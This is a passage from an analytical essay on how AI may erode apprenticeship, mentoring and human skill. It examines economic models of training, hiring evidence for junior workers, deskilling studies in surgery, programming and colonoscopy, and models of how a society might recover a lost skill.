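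For example, suppose that pupils have ten hours, that skill grows with the square root of teaching time, and that both skills start out equally valuable. Both planners then give each skill five hours. If AI makes teaching A 1.5 times as productive but halves the wage for skill A, the naive planner raises A to 6.9 hours and the informed planner cuts it to 3.6. If the wage fell by only a fifth, the informed planner would raise A too, to 5.9 hours. The naive planner would still give A too much time, but the two planners move in opposite directions only when the wage effect is large.

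Peterson suggests that the skills that are easy to teach with AI are also easy for AI to replace. The evidence comes from a pilot survey of 20 educators, who were not a random sample. Each educator rated how much AI would help to teach eight skills. The survey covered 90 skills, so each skill received fewer than two ratings on average. Peterson compared these ratings with a language model's ranking of how replaceable each skill would be over the next five to ten years. The ratings and the ranking were moderately correlated (0.377 on a scale from −1 to 1), but both are predictions, and Peterson calls the evidence suggestive.

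Peterson's model assumes that AI remains available. If people had to take work back from AI, the wage for skill A would presumably recover, and the naive planner's pupils would have the skills that employers needed, which the informed planner's school would have spent years cutting. The naive planner's apparent mistake could therefore preserve practitioners, though few people would have practised teaching those skills if AI had done most of the teaching.

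### Where there was no teacher

AI lessons replace nobody when a school has no teacher for the subject, or when a child never had a private tutor. Doucet cites a UNESCO projection that the world will be short of nearly 44 million primary and secondary teachers by 2030. The figure covers all the teachers countries need to recruit, and UNESCO attributes a little under 60% of it to teachers leaving the profession. The remaining posts, roughly 18 million, are new, so an AI tutor in one of them would not replace anyone. But if AI fills a post when a teacher leaves, the number of practising teachers falls even though schools dismiss nobody.

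AI could also increase teaching capacity if more teachers stayed in the job because they had less preparation to do. But unless rules require a human teacher, a government that is satisfied with AI lessons in a village school has less reason to train a teacher for that school.

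## Apprenticeship, junior jobs and the supply of future mentors

Schools pay people to teach, but in most other workplaces teaching is a by-product of getting the work done. A senior lawyer corrects a junior's draft because the client needs a sound contract, and the junior learns from the corrections. If AI writes the draft, the senior corrects the AI's work and no junior learns from the corrections. Premise 3 therefore applies to law firms, software companies and operating theatres as well as to classrooms.

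### How juniors pay for their training

Training a junior is expensive, and an employer may not recover the cost. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that when a skill is useful to many employers, a rival can hire the trainee after someone else has paid for the training. Employers therefore have little reason to teach such skills unless the trainees bear the cost. Few trainees have the money, so they do routine work for less than it is worth instead.

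In *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, the London School of Economics economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that can bill a first-year associate at $400 to $600 an hour for reviewing contracts. At 2,000 billed hours a year, the associate brings in $800,000 to $1.2 million, which covers the salary and helps pay for the time partners spend on supervision. Reading documents for weeks before a deal also teaches the associate what normal clauses look like, how parties negotiate and where to look for risks, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession.

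AI threatens this bargain when it can do the routine work more cheaply. A client has no reason to pay $400 for an hour of reading that software can do in minutes. The firm will still want experienced lawyers in ten years, but training them becomes a pure cost, and a rival can still hire them afterwards. Luis Rayo of Northwestern University, who studies apprenticeships with Garicano, says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

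### Juniors who keep their jobs but lose their best mentors

AI could harm training even if no junior loses their job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) shows how with a mathematical model. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and each needs a fixed set of routine tasks done in order to produce anything. Machines do some of these tasks and novices do the rest. A novice picks up an expert's tacit knowledge by working alongside them, and enters the next period exactly as skilled as that expert.

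In one model, there are as many novices as experts, but each working expert needs more than one novice, so the least skilled experts get none. Each generation is more skilled than the last because novices learn only from the more skilled experts. Novices in this model are as keen to learn as ever, unlike the people in a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, who put less effort into learning because AI can do it for them.

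If AI takes over some of the novices' tasks, each working expert needs fewer novices. With the values Ide uses to illustrate the model, the number falls from 1.7 to 1.2. With 100 novices and 100 experts, the best 59 experts trained all the novices before the change, but they train only 71 after it. The other 29 novices go to the next 24 experts, who previously had none. All 100 novices still have jobs, but 29 of them now learn from someone less skilled than anyone who trained novices before.

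Ide compares output with and without the new automation. The first divided by the second is

(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/n)^−(1−θ) × (1 − Δ/n)^(θt)

Here *m/h* is how many times more productive a machine is than a novice at a task, *n* is the number of novices each expert needed before the change (Ide writes it as *N* − *I*), and Δ is how many fewer each expert needs now. The value of θ, between 0 and 1, is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest, and *t* is the number of periods since the change.

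The first factor is the gain from using a better machine. The second is the gain from experts who had no novices but can now get some and start producing. The third factor equals one at first and then shrinks every period, because novices who learned from weaker experts become weaker mentors themselves. In Ide's illustration, *m/h* is 2, *n* is 1.7, and Δ and θ are both 0.5. The first two factors multiply to 1.68, and the third falls by 16% each period. In the table, 100 is the output at the time of the change without the new automation.

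| Periods since the change | Output without new automation | Output with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 168 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 130 | 184 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 170 | 202 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 222 | 221 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 289 | 242 | 0.84 |

Judging by Ide's discount factor, a period lasts about ten years, so the automated economy would fall behind after roughly thirty. The numbers are illustrative, and output never falls in either column. A change can look like a large success for a generation while slowing the spread of skill.

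The best experts cause this slowdown, even though everyone might prefer to avoid it. Novices who work with a top expert earn more later, so in the model they accept lower wages to work with better experts. But wages cannot fall below zero, and novices have no savings and cannot borrow against a skill that a lender can't repossess. Top experts therefore have more applicants than places and cannot charge for them. When a machine can do a novice's tasks, the expert compares it with the value of the novice's labour and ignores most of what the novice would have gained from the place.

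Automation can then leave society worse off overall if people care enough about the future. With Ide's illustrative values and free machines, this happens when people value a benefit one period away at more than about 62% of the same benefit today. Ide's own figure for this threshold is 66%. A loss would be more likely if the machines cost money.

This model supports premise 3 only indirectly. After the change, the number of experts who train novices rises from 59 to 83, but their average skill falls. Teaching capacity includes quality, so this still counts as harm, but the society does not run out of mentors. Mentors would run out only if AI took over so much work that each expert needed fewer than one novice, a case that Ide leaves out of the main results. If 100 experts needed only 80 novices, 20 novices would learn nothing. If those 20 never became mentors and the ratio stayed the same,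 the next generation of experts would train 64 people and the one after that 51.

The model also treats the most skilled expert as the best mentor, although nurses who are excellent at the bedside can be poor at training new nurses. Ide cites some evidence that mentors matter at work, from research by Emanuel and colleagues on engineers at a large American company whose offices closed and later reopened. Younger engineers got more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. That research compares having a mentor nearby with not having one, so it can't show how much a novice loses by moving from an excellent mentor to a good one.

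### When experts can take on more juniors

AI also saves experts time, which they could use to supervise more people. Ide adds this to a second version of the model, in which an expert can run several projects at once. The number of juniors can then rise or fall, depending on how much supervision time AI saves.

Suppose a partner in a law firm has 40 hours a week for supervision. Each deal needs two juniors, and each junior takes 10 hours to supervise, so the partner can run two deals with four juniors. AI then takes over one junior's work on every deal, and checking it takes 2 hours per deal. Each deal now needs 12 hours of supervision, so the partner can run 3.3 deals with 3.3 juniors. Even if the AI needed no checking, the partner could supervise only four juniors, the same number as before.

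The number of juniors can rise above four only if automating some of the work makes the rest easier to supervise. If the AI caught a junior's routine mistakes, for example, the junior might need only 6 hours of supervision instead of 10. A deal would then take 8 hours of the partner's time, and the partner could run five deals with five juniors. The firm would also have to find clients for the extra deals, which Ide's model assumes it can do.

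Ide describes two other ways technology can leave training unharmed or improve it. If AI takes over tasks that teach nothing, such as formatting documents, output rises and novices learn as much as before. AI may also create new work for juniors. The electronic spreadsheet took over arithmetic that clerks had done by hand, but gave junior analysts new tasks, such as cleaning data and checking complicated formulas. In Ide's model, such tasks lead the best experts to take on more novices, which spreads skill faster.

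Ide thinks the hiring evidence so far fits displacement better than expansion, but notes that nobody has yet tracked which mentors the affected juniors end up with. Press reports suggest that some graduates are going to smaller, less prestigious firms that used to struggle to attract them. The model predicts this pattern, but it also occurs in any weak job market.

### How good AI can get before training stops paying

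*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) examines the bargain between one junior and one senior. AI does the basic work that juniors used to offer, which makes them less valuable at the start. It also makes fully trained people more productive, which gives juniors more to learn and makes advanced juniors more valuable. The paper combines these two effects in the "expertise leverage ratio", which is the output of a fully trained person using AI divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Another version of the paper divides by the output of AI alone, which gives much the same result.

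If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is certain to be at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI. Below *e*, it may become less profitable. The senior has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. The junior works unpaid during training and may leave at any time. A senior who taught everything on the first day would lose the junior on the second, so the senior has to teach gradually and always hold back enough to make staying worthwhile. If people discount future earnings at a rate *r* a year, a training period of *T* years has to start with the junior at e^(−rT) of a graduate's productivity. Longer training gives the senior more years of free work, but from a less productive junior. The senior's profit is proportional to

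T × e^(−rT)

This is highest when *T* = 1/*r*, so the junior starts at 1/*e*, or about 37%, of a graduate's productivity. If AI alone can do less than 37% of what a graduate does, it only replaces work below the junior's starting point and doesn't affect the bargain. If it can do more, the junior has to start at a higher level of productivity.

Suppose that *r* is 10% and AI alone does legal work worth $100,000 a year. If a fully trained lawyer using AI produces $400,000 a year, the ratio is 4. The junior starts out producing about $147,000 a year, comfortably more than AI alone, and training lasts ten years.

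If the trained lawyer produces only $200,000, the ratio is 2. The best starting point for the senior would have been $74,000, but AI already does more than that, so the junior has to start at $100,000, and training lasts about seven years. The senior's profit is only 6% lower than it would be without competition from AI, so profit doesn't drop suddenly when the ratio falls below *e*, at least in this simplified version. It falls faster as AI's output approaches the trained lawyer's. Once AI alone can do $167,000 of work, the ratio is 1.2, training lasts less than two years, and the profit is 59% lower. A senior whose own time is expensive might stop training people well before that.

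Shorter training could let a society replace its mentors faster, if juniors really could become experts in seven years instead of ten. But somebody first has to bring them up to AI's level without getting any useful work in return. Rayo suggests in Kellogg Insight that universities could do this, which would place the burden on education at a time when AI may be changing it too.

The two models also differ about which juniors are at risk. In Ide's model, the top experts take on fewer juniors while less skilled experts take on more. In Garicano and Rayo's, the danger is greatest in occupations where a trained person adds little to what AI can do alone. The skills of those occupations may be the ones a society would miss least, unless its AI stopped working.

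### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on junior hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records for millions of American workers, up to June 2026, from the payroll company ADP. The paper finds no sign that AI has destroyed jobs across the whole economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap.

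The 19% gap is relative. For instance, if employment of young people in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would mean their employment in exposed jobs was about 89. The gap has grown steadily since Brynjolfsson and his co-authors first reported it in August 2025, and it was 16% in the earlier version that Ide cites.

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed the decline on interest rates rather than AI. American rates began to rise in March 2022, and ChatGPT appeared that November, so a decline that began around then fits either explanation. The age pattern also fits either one, because employers that need to save money usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and a hiring freeze mainly affects the young. Technology companies, which employ many people in exposed occupations, had also hired unusually heavily in 2021.

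Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer the critics. Their estimates allow for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a few bad years at firms with many exposed workers would not be enough to explain the results. The critics would have to show that tight money led firms to cut young programmers while sparing both older programmers and young people in other jobs. That could have happened, but it is a more specific claim than the general one about interest rates.

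Other studies have produced mixed results. Ide cites research by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to firms that didn't, with no change for senior staff. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may differ in other ways. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, notes that researchers have found similar effects on young workers in Britain. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had spread widely and changed people's tasks but had little measurable effect on earnings. Johnston and Makridis found gains for younger American workers, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute to insufficiently detailed data.

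Another weakness of most of these studies is that they don't show whether a particular employer stopped hiring because of AI. As Brookings explains, researchers typically combine employment records, which show who has a job in each occupation, with a measure of how exposed the occupation is to AI or how much people in it use AI.

Fewer young people are probably entering some occupations exposed to AI, and it is reasonably likely that AI is part of the reason. If the gap lasted and the missing workers never entered these occupations later, that age group would have about a fifth fewer potential mentors. That would be a noticeable loss, but the remaining four-fifths could still train a new generation if they had learned the work properly, which payroll records don't measure.

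### What juniors learn beside a machine

A junior who keeps their job and has an excellent mentor may still fail to learn if AI does the work. Employers may find this problem, called never-skilling, hard to notice. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that many employers treat early productivity as a sign of long-run potential. Once AI raises everyone's output, that signal becomes unreliable, and a firm could promote people who cannot do the work without AI into mentoring roles.

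One of the clearest cases comes from surgical robots that use no AI. Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, spent two years comparing how trainee surgeons learned open and robotic surgery at five American hospitals. He also interviewed people at 13 more and published the results in 2019. In open surgery, the surgeon needs extra hands, so the trainee starts by holding tissue aside, then stitches, then does larger parts of the operation as their skill grows. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls all the instruments from a console and doesn't need the trainee's help. Trainees are also slower at the controls and more likely to make a mistake, so those in the study spent most of their time watching.

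Only a minority of the trainees became competent with the robot, and they did so partly by breaking the norms of their profession. They specialised in robotic surgery early, which weakened their general training. They practised on simulators and studied recordings at length. They also found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Expert surgeons were in the room the whole time and still knew how to teach, but the operation could now go ahead without the trainee.

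The study relied on observation and interviews, so it can't precisely estimate how much skill the trainees lost. It also covers the technology's early years, and hospitals can adapt, for example by giving trainees a second console.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin measured the effect of AI on learning more directly in an experiment published in January 2026. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two short Python tasks using a library new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on how the library worked, without AI.

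The programmers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check what an AI has written. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A likely reason for the gap in scores is that programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves.

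Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Programmers who mostly had it write or repair the code scored below 40% on average, while those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it produced, scored 65% or more, close to the group without AI. These subgroups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning. The experiment also covered only one session and tested people immediately afterwards. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the result ran against the company's commercial interest.

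A third study found the opposite and is the best workplace evidence against premise 3. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. During each customer chat, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, marking those from the company's best agents, so it could pass on some of what those agents did well.

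Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. According to Brookings, novice and low-skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly changed. After two months with the assistant, new agents performed about as well as agents who had worked for more than six months without it.

These gains alone would show only that the assistant was useful. But Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could also look at how agents did during its occasional unexpected outages. Agents who had been using the assistant still dealt with customers faster than they had before getting it, so they kept part of the gain. The effect was larger for agents who had used it for longer and for those who had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests that agents had learned from the assistant, since those who relied on it most should otherwise have struggled most without it.

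This result also weakens Ide's argument. In Ide's model, skill spreads slowly because a top expert can work with only a few novices. An AI assistant that has learned from the best agents can advise thousands of people at once, including those with mediocre human mentors. Ide accepts that AI might spread expertise in this way and leaves it for future research.

The finding has limits. Brookings argues that customer support largely involves finding existing information, and that results from such work don't answer the worry about how people develop expertise. An agent also learns within minutes whether an answer has solved the customer's problem, whereas a lawyer may not discover a badly drafted clause for years. The outages were temporary, so they can't show what agents would remember after a year without the assistant. Nobody tested whether the agents could train a newcomer.

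The support agents also handled every conversation themselves and decided what to send, whereas the trainee surgeons watched and the lowest-scoring programmers let the assistant write the code. The agents kept doing their work regularly, with help, so they had not delegated it in the strict sense. On this reading, AI assistance can train juniors well as long as the employer still needs them to do the job, a need that disappeared in robotic surgery.

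An experiment by Wiles and colleagues suggests that doing a task with AI's help doesn't always teach the skill. People who had AI during a task designed to build a skill did much better while they had it, but showed no significant advantage once they had to work without it. They did not do worse either, so the AI seems to have taught them little without harming them.

### Why each firm leaves the training to others

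*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) argues that employers have too little reason to train juniors, even though they will need experts later. The title refers to shared pastures, where each herder gains by adding another animal and all of them suffer when the grass runs out. Lovett treats the experts in a profession as a similar shared resource. A firm that stops hiring juniors keeps all the savings, but the resulting shortage of experts hurts every firm that might later want to hire one.

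Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 firms each train one expert a year at a cost of $300,000. Each expert is worth $1 million in total, spread evenly over all the firms because people change jobs. A firm that stops training saves $300,000 and loses only $10,000, its share of the missing expert's value. Every firm has the same incentive to stop, but if they all do, each saves $300,000 and loses $1 million.

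Firms had this incentive before AI too, yet professions survived. Lovett argues that this was because firms needed juniors for routine work, and the juniors became experts as a side effect. In the example, a junior whose routine work earned the firm $300,000 would have cost nothing to train. No one had set out to maintain the profession's supply of experts, so when AI removes the need for junior labour, there may be no rule or institution to ensure that new experts are trained.

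The result depends on how much of an expert's value stays with the firm that trained them. If half of it did, because people dislike moving or because rivals can't easily tell who is good, the firm would get at least $500,000 for its $300,000 and would keep training. Lovett acknowledges that such imperfections have always led firms to do some training. Juniors can also pay for more of their own training before they start work, as law students already do, though that is harder for skills people can learn only on the job.

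Lovett calls the depletion of a whole profession a prediction rather than an observation, and expects it to vary between occupations. Lovett considers software engineering, financial analysis and legal research the most vulnerable, because AI can do much of the junior work and regulators require little supervised practice. Medicine and engineering have stricter rules. Nursing and the building trades are among the less vulnerable occupations, since people learn them largely through physical work that AI can't yet do. This suggests that the invented hospital is not a typical case. A hospital could lose its paper routines within fifteen years, but it will probably still need new nurses at the bedside, and experienced nurses can teach them.

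In the vulnerable occupations, a shortage would take years to become visible, because the experts a firm can hire today learned their trade five to twenty years ago, at firms that were still taking on juniors. Lovett estimates that if employers began cutting junior posts in 2023, a shortage of experienced people would appear between about 2030 and 2045. Experts' pay should then rise, which would give firms a reason to train again and juniors a reason to accept worse terms in return for training. But higher pay mostly moves existing experts between employers, and a firm that wanted to train new ones would have to hire mentors from the same depleted pool.

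## How fast teaching capacity is lost and regained

A depleted pool of mentors can refill, because some of the people a mentor trains go on to train others. The pool grows slowly at first, then faster. Arithmetic with invented figures shows roughly how long recovery might take and when it fails.

### From a few teachers to many

Suppose each teacher trains ten people in four years, two of the ten become teachers, and 10% of the existing teachers leave over the same period. Out of 100 teachers, 90 stay and 200 new ones join them, so the number grows 2.9-fold in each four-year cycle. With other figures, the growth per cycle is

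g = 1 − q + rs

Here *q* is the share of teachers who leave, *r* is the number of people each teacher trains, and *s* is the share of those people who become teachers. If the number of teachers grows by a factor of *g* each cycle, going from N₀ teachers to N takes ln(N/N₀)/ln *g* cycles. Going from 100 teachers to 10,000 takes 4.3 cycles, or about 17 years. Starting from 10 teachers, it takes 6.5 cycles, or about 26 years. A society that starts with a tenth as many teachers therefore reaches 10,000 about nine years later.

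The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| Training arrangement | Growth per cycle | Years from 100 teachers to 10,000 | Years from 10 teachers to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten trainees per teacher, two become teachers, 10% of teachers leave | 2.9 | 17 | 26 |
| The same, but five of the ten become teachers | 5.9 | 10 | 16 |
| One trainee a year, one in five becomes a teacher, 10% of teachers leave | 1.7 | 35 | 52 |
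| One trainee a year, one in ten becomes a teacher, half of teachers leave | 0.9 | Never | Never |

The third row resembles bedside nursing, where a mentor ideally trains one novice at a time. Having to train people individually adds more time here than losing nine-tenths of the teachers does.

In the last row, most of the teachers are close to retirement. The chain dies out whenever fewer people become teachers than leave, which happens when *rs* is smaller than *q*. Here, for every 100 teachers, 50 leave and 40 join each cycle. The number of teachers falls by only 10% per cycle, and 59 remain after 20 years, so people might not notice the decline for a long time.

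If AI did all the teaching, nobody new would become a teacher. With 40-year careers and evenly spread ages, a group of 100 teachers would lose 10 to retirement every four years, leaving 10 after 36 years. Those 10 could still train new teachers, but reaching 10,000 teachers would take about 27 years because all 10 would retire during the first training cycle. After 40 years, only retired teachers willing to return could train new ones. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that people can still teach after decades without practice.

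The arithmetic also assumes that all teachers are equally good. In Morgan and colleagues' flint experiment, advice got worse as each hurried learner taught the next, and a society that turned half its trainees into teachers would risk the same decline.

### A model of capability and delegation

Counting teachers leaves out why people stop practising in the first place. Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, who are electrical engineers, try to include this in *The enrichment paradox*. Their first equation describes how human capability, *H*, changes over time:

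dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Both *H* and the share of tasks people delegate, *D*, run from 0 to 1. The first half of the equation describes learning, at a rate α. The factor (1 − *D*) is there because people learn only from the tasks they still do, and (1 − *H*) because progress slows as they approach mastery. Existing capability makes learning easier, and ε is the small capacity to learn that remains when people have no capability. The second half describes forgetting, at a rate β.

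In most of the simulations, the learning rate α is 0.05 and the forgetting rate β is 0.03. If people have 80% of full capability and delegate 10% of their tasks, learning adds about 0.007 per unit of time and forgetting removes about 0.002, so capability rises. If they delegate half their tasks, learning adds 0.004 and forgetting removes 0.012, so capability falls. At this level of capability, people lose skill if they delegate more than about a quarter of their tasks.

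The second equation describes how delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

*K* is AI capability on the same scale as *H*, and γ is how strongly people respond to the gap between the two. Social pressure grows with D̄, the average level of delegation in the population, and δ is the strength of that pressure. The factor D(1 − D) keeps delegation between 0 and 1.

The equations have two stable states, meaning states that people return to after a small disturbance. In one, people are fully capable and delegate nothing. This state is stable as long as *K* is below 1. In the other, which is stable for any value of *K*, people delegate everything and can do nothing themselves. The state a society reaches depends on where it starts, so two societies with identical AI could end up at opposite extremes.

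Park, Kim and Han also claim that capability collapses abruptly once *K* passes a threshold of about 0.85. They base this on simulations of 100 people over 200 time steps, run 50 times at each of 50 levels of AI capability. Average final capability stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and under 0.05 at 0.95.

In the equations themselves, the independent state remains stable until *K* reaches 1. Park, Kim and Han attribute the earlier collapse, at 0.85, to random variation, which pushes some of the simulated people towards dependence. The threshold probably also depends on where the simulated people start, because the model has two stable states. They all begin with capability near 0.8 and delegation near 0.1. Changing the other settings moved the threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92.

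Park, Kim and Han placed real AI systems on this scale by dividing the systems' scores on four tests, including the American medical licensing and bar exams, by experts' scores. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, just above the threshold, but a lower published estimate of its bar-exam performance would put it at 0.83, just below. Test scores are also a poor guide to how well AI does a whole job, and Park, Kim and Han accept that the scores may overstate it. They call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from the model.

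### How irreversible the loss is

According to Park, Kim and Han, a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. But their timescale, 1/(αε), reflects only the slow start of a recovery. If people stop delegating altogether, *D* is 0 and the first equation becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Integrating this from *H* = 0 gives the time a society needs to regain half its capability:

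t = ln((1 + 2ε)/ε) / (α(1 + ε))

| ε | Time to regain half of capability | Park, Kim and Han's timescale, 1/(αε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3/α | 10/α |
| 0.01 | 4.6/α | 100/α |
| 0.001 | 6.9/α | 1,000/α |
| 0.000001 | 13.8/α | 1,000,000/α |
| 0 | Never | Never |

Each tenfold cut in ε adds about 2.3/α to the recovery time. The teacher arithmetic follows the same pattern, because growth in both cases depends on how much is already there. The growth rate in the first row of the teacher table corresponds to an α of about 0.27 a year. At that rate, half recovery takes 17 years when ε is 0.01 and 26 years when it is 0.001.

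Park, Kim and Han give inconsistent figures for the time to half recovery. Their supplement gives about 2,000 time units when α is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, but the formula gives 92. A test in the main text gives 77.8, close to what the equation predicts if people start with 1% of full capability.

They suggest that training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships all keep ε up. If so, ε measures a society's remaining means of teaching. Losing most of them would delay recovery only modestly, but losing all of them would prevent it, because learning never starts when ε and *H* are both zero. The revival of Wôpanâak from documents and related languages suggests that ε rarely reaches zero when the last teacher dies. For that to happen, a society would also have to lose its records and any neighbours with a similar skill.

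The recovery time in years depends on α, which nobody has measured for a society relearning a skill. Park, Kim and Han set it at 1 when they estimate forgetting and 0.05 in their simulations, and get 0.013 when they fit the model to school test scores. If that last figure is a yearly rate, half recovery would take about 350 years, so "centuries" could still be right, but because of slow learning rather than a small ε. The historical recoveries that took ten to fifteen years point to much faster learning. If those groups had started from zero with ε at 0.01, they would have needed an α between 0.3 and 0.5 a year. Most of them still had some teachers, so their α was probably lower, but recoveries that fast are hard to reconcile with 0.013.

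Recovery also requires people to stop delegating, or to delegate much less. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.03, capability stays close to zero unless people do about three-eighths of their tasks themselves. If a society's AI failed, people would have to do all of them, but the second equation cannot represent this. Even when *K* is zero, meaning that AI can do nothing, full delegation remains stable because people copy one another. To simulate an AI failure, Park, Kim and Han have to override the equation and set delegation to zero for that step.

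### One measurement for each skill

Park, Kim and Han estimated the forgetting rate, β, from studies of four skills. For each skill, they took one measured decline and calculated the β that would produce it over the same period.

| Skill | Decline | Period | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Finding growths in the bowel | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
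| Finding one's way without GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Awareness in the cockpit | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Because the model has one adjustable number and one measurement for each skill, it would have fit every skill perfectly whatever the studies had found, as Park, Kim and Han acknowledge.

Some of the declines are doubtful too. The 17% for mathematics, from the Turkish experiment by Bastani and colleagues, is the gap between pupils who practised with a chatbot and those who did not. It reflects what the first group failed to learn, so it cannot measure how fast anyone forgets. The GPS study found a strong correlation between using GPS and losing spatial memory, but a correlation does not show how large the loss was. For pilots, 38% is the share who failed certain tasks in a simulator, but Park, Kim and Han treat it as a 38% fall in average capability.

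Their largest test uses PISA mathematics scores for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with the share of people using the internet as a proxy for delegation. The model accounts for about 95% of the variation in scores with three adjustable numbers, but an equation like this also needs a starting value for each country. If those values come from the first round of scores, the fit relies on another 15 numbers. A country that scores well in one round usually scores well in the next, so even a poor theory could then match the data closely.

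Internet use also rose almost everywhere during those years, along with much else that could affect schools. Park, Kim and Han point out that scores were already falling before the pandemic. But the average for developed countries fell 11 points between 2003 and 2018 and another 17 by 2022, so most of the drop came in the period that included the school closures. The last of these tests took place in the year ChatGPT appeared, so hardly any pupils could have used a chatbot for mathematics before taking it.

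None of this evidence comes from people who lost nearly all of a skill and then had to do without the technology, so it can't show how quickly such people could regain the skill, or whether they could.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The colonoscopy figure comes from the best-known study of deskilling through AI, published in 2025 by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and in the three months after, when the doctors were using it for some of their other patients.

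*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, across 1,443 procedures. The HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point fall. Park, Kim and Han cite it as a 21% drop, which is relative to the starting rate.

Sánchez treats this as a signal that needs confirming, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes over the same months. Patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, or doctors may have paid less attention whenever the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

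A Norwegian trial suggests that the effect may not last. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

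| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After allowing for differences between individual doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group between the first phase and the last. They suggest that deskilling could be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they did not come from rival teams.

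The Norwegian result is reassuring but imprecise. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher than before it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they started using it. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its findings "a reassuring signal". The evidence on never-skilling is thinner. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later performed better on their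 own, but the study included only six doctors.

These doctors all still guided the camera and inspected the bowel themselves, so they had not really delegated the work. The studies are evidence of how a little help affects people who still practise every day. A doctor whose detection rate has fallen by a fifth can probably regain it within months. That recovery would fit Park, Kim and Han's equations, but it would fit most other theories equally well.

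### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

Skills can also decline because people see less point in learning them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this with two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms, concerns one case. In the model, context-specific knowledge is worthless without the general knowledge needed to interpret it.

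People learn mainly to solve their own problems, but their effort also adds a little to what everyone knows. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare fault might post the solution online. If AI solves the problem instead, the programmer has less reason to investigate and nothing to post. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to AI.

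General knowledge also goes out of date, so a community has to keep replenishing it. In simplified notation, the model's rule is

1/X′ = 1/(X + C) + V

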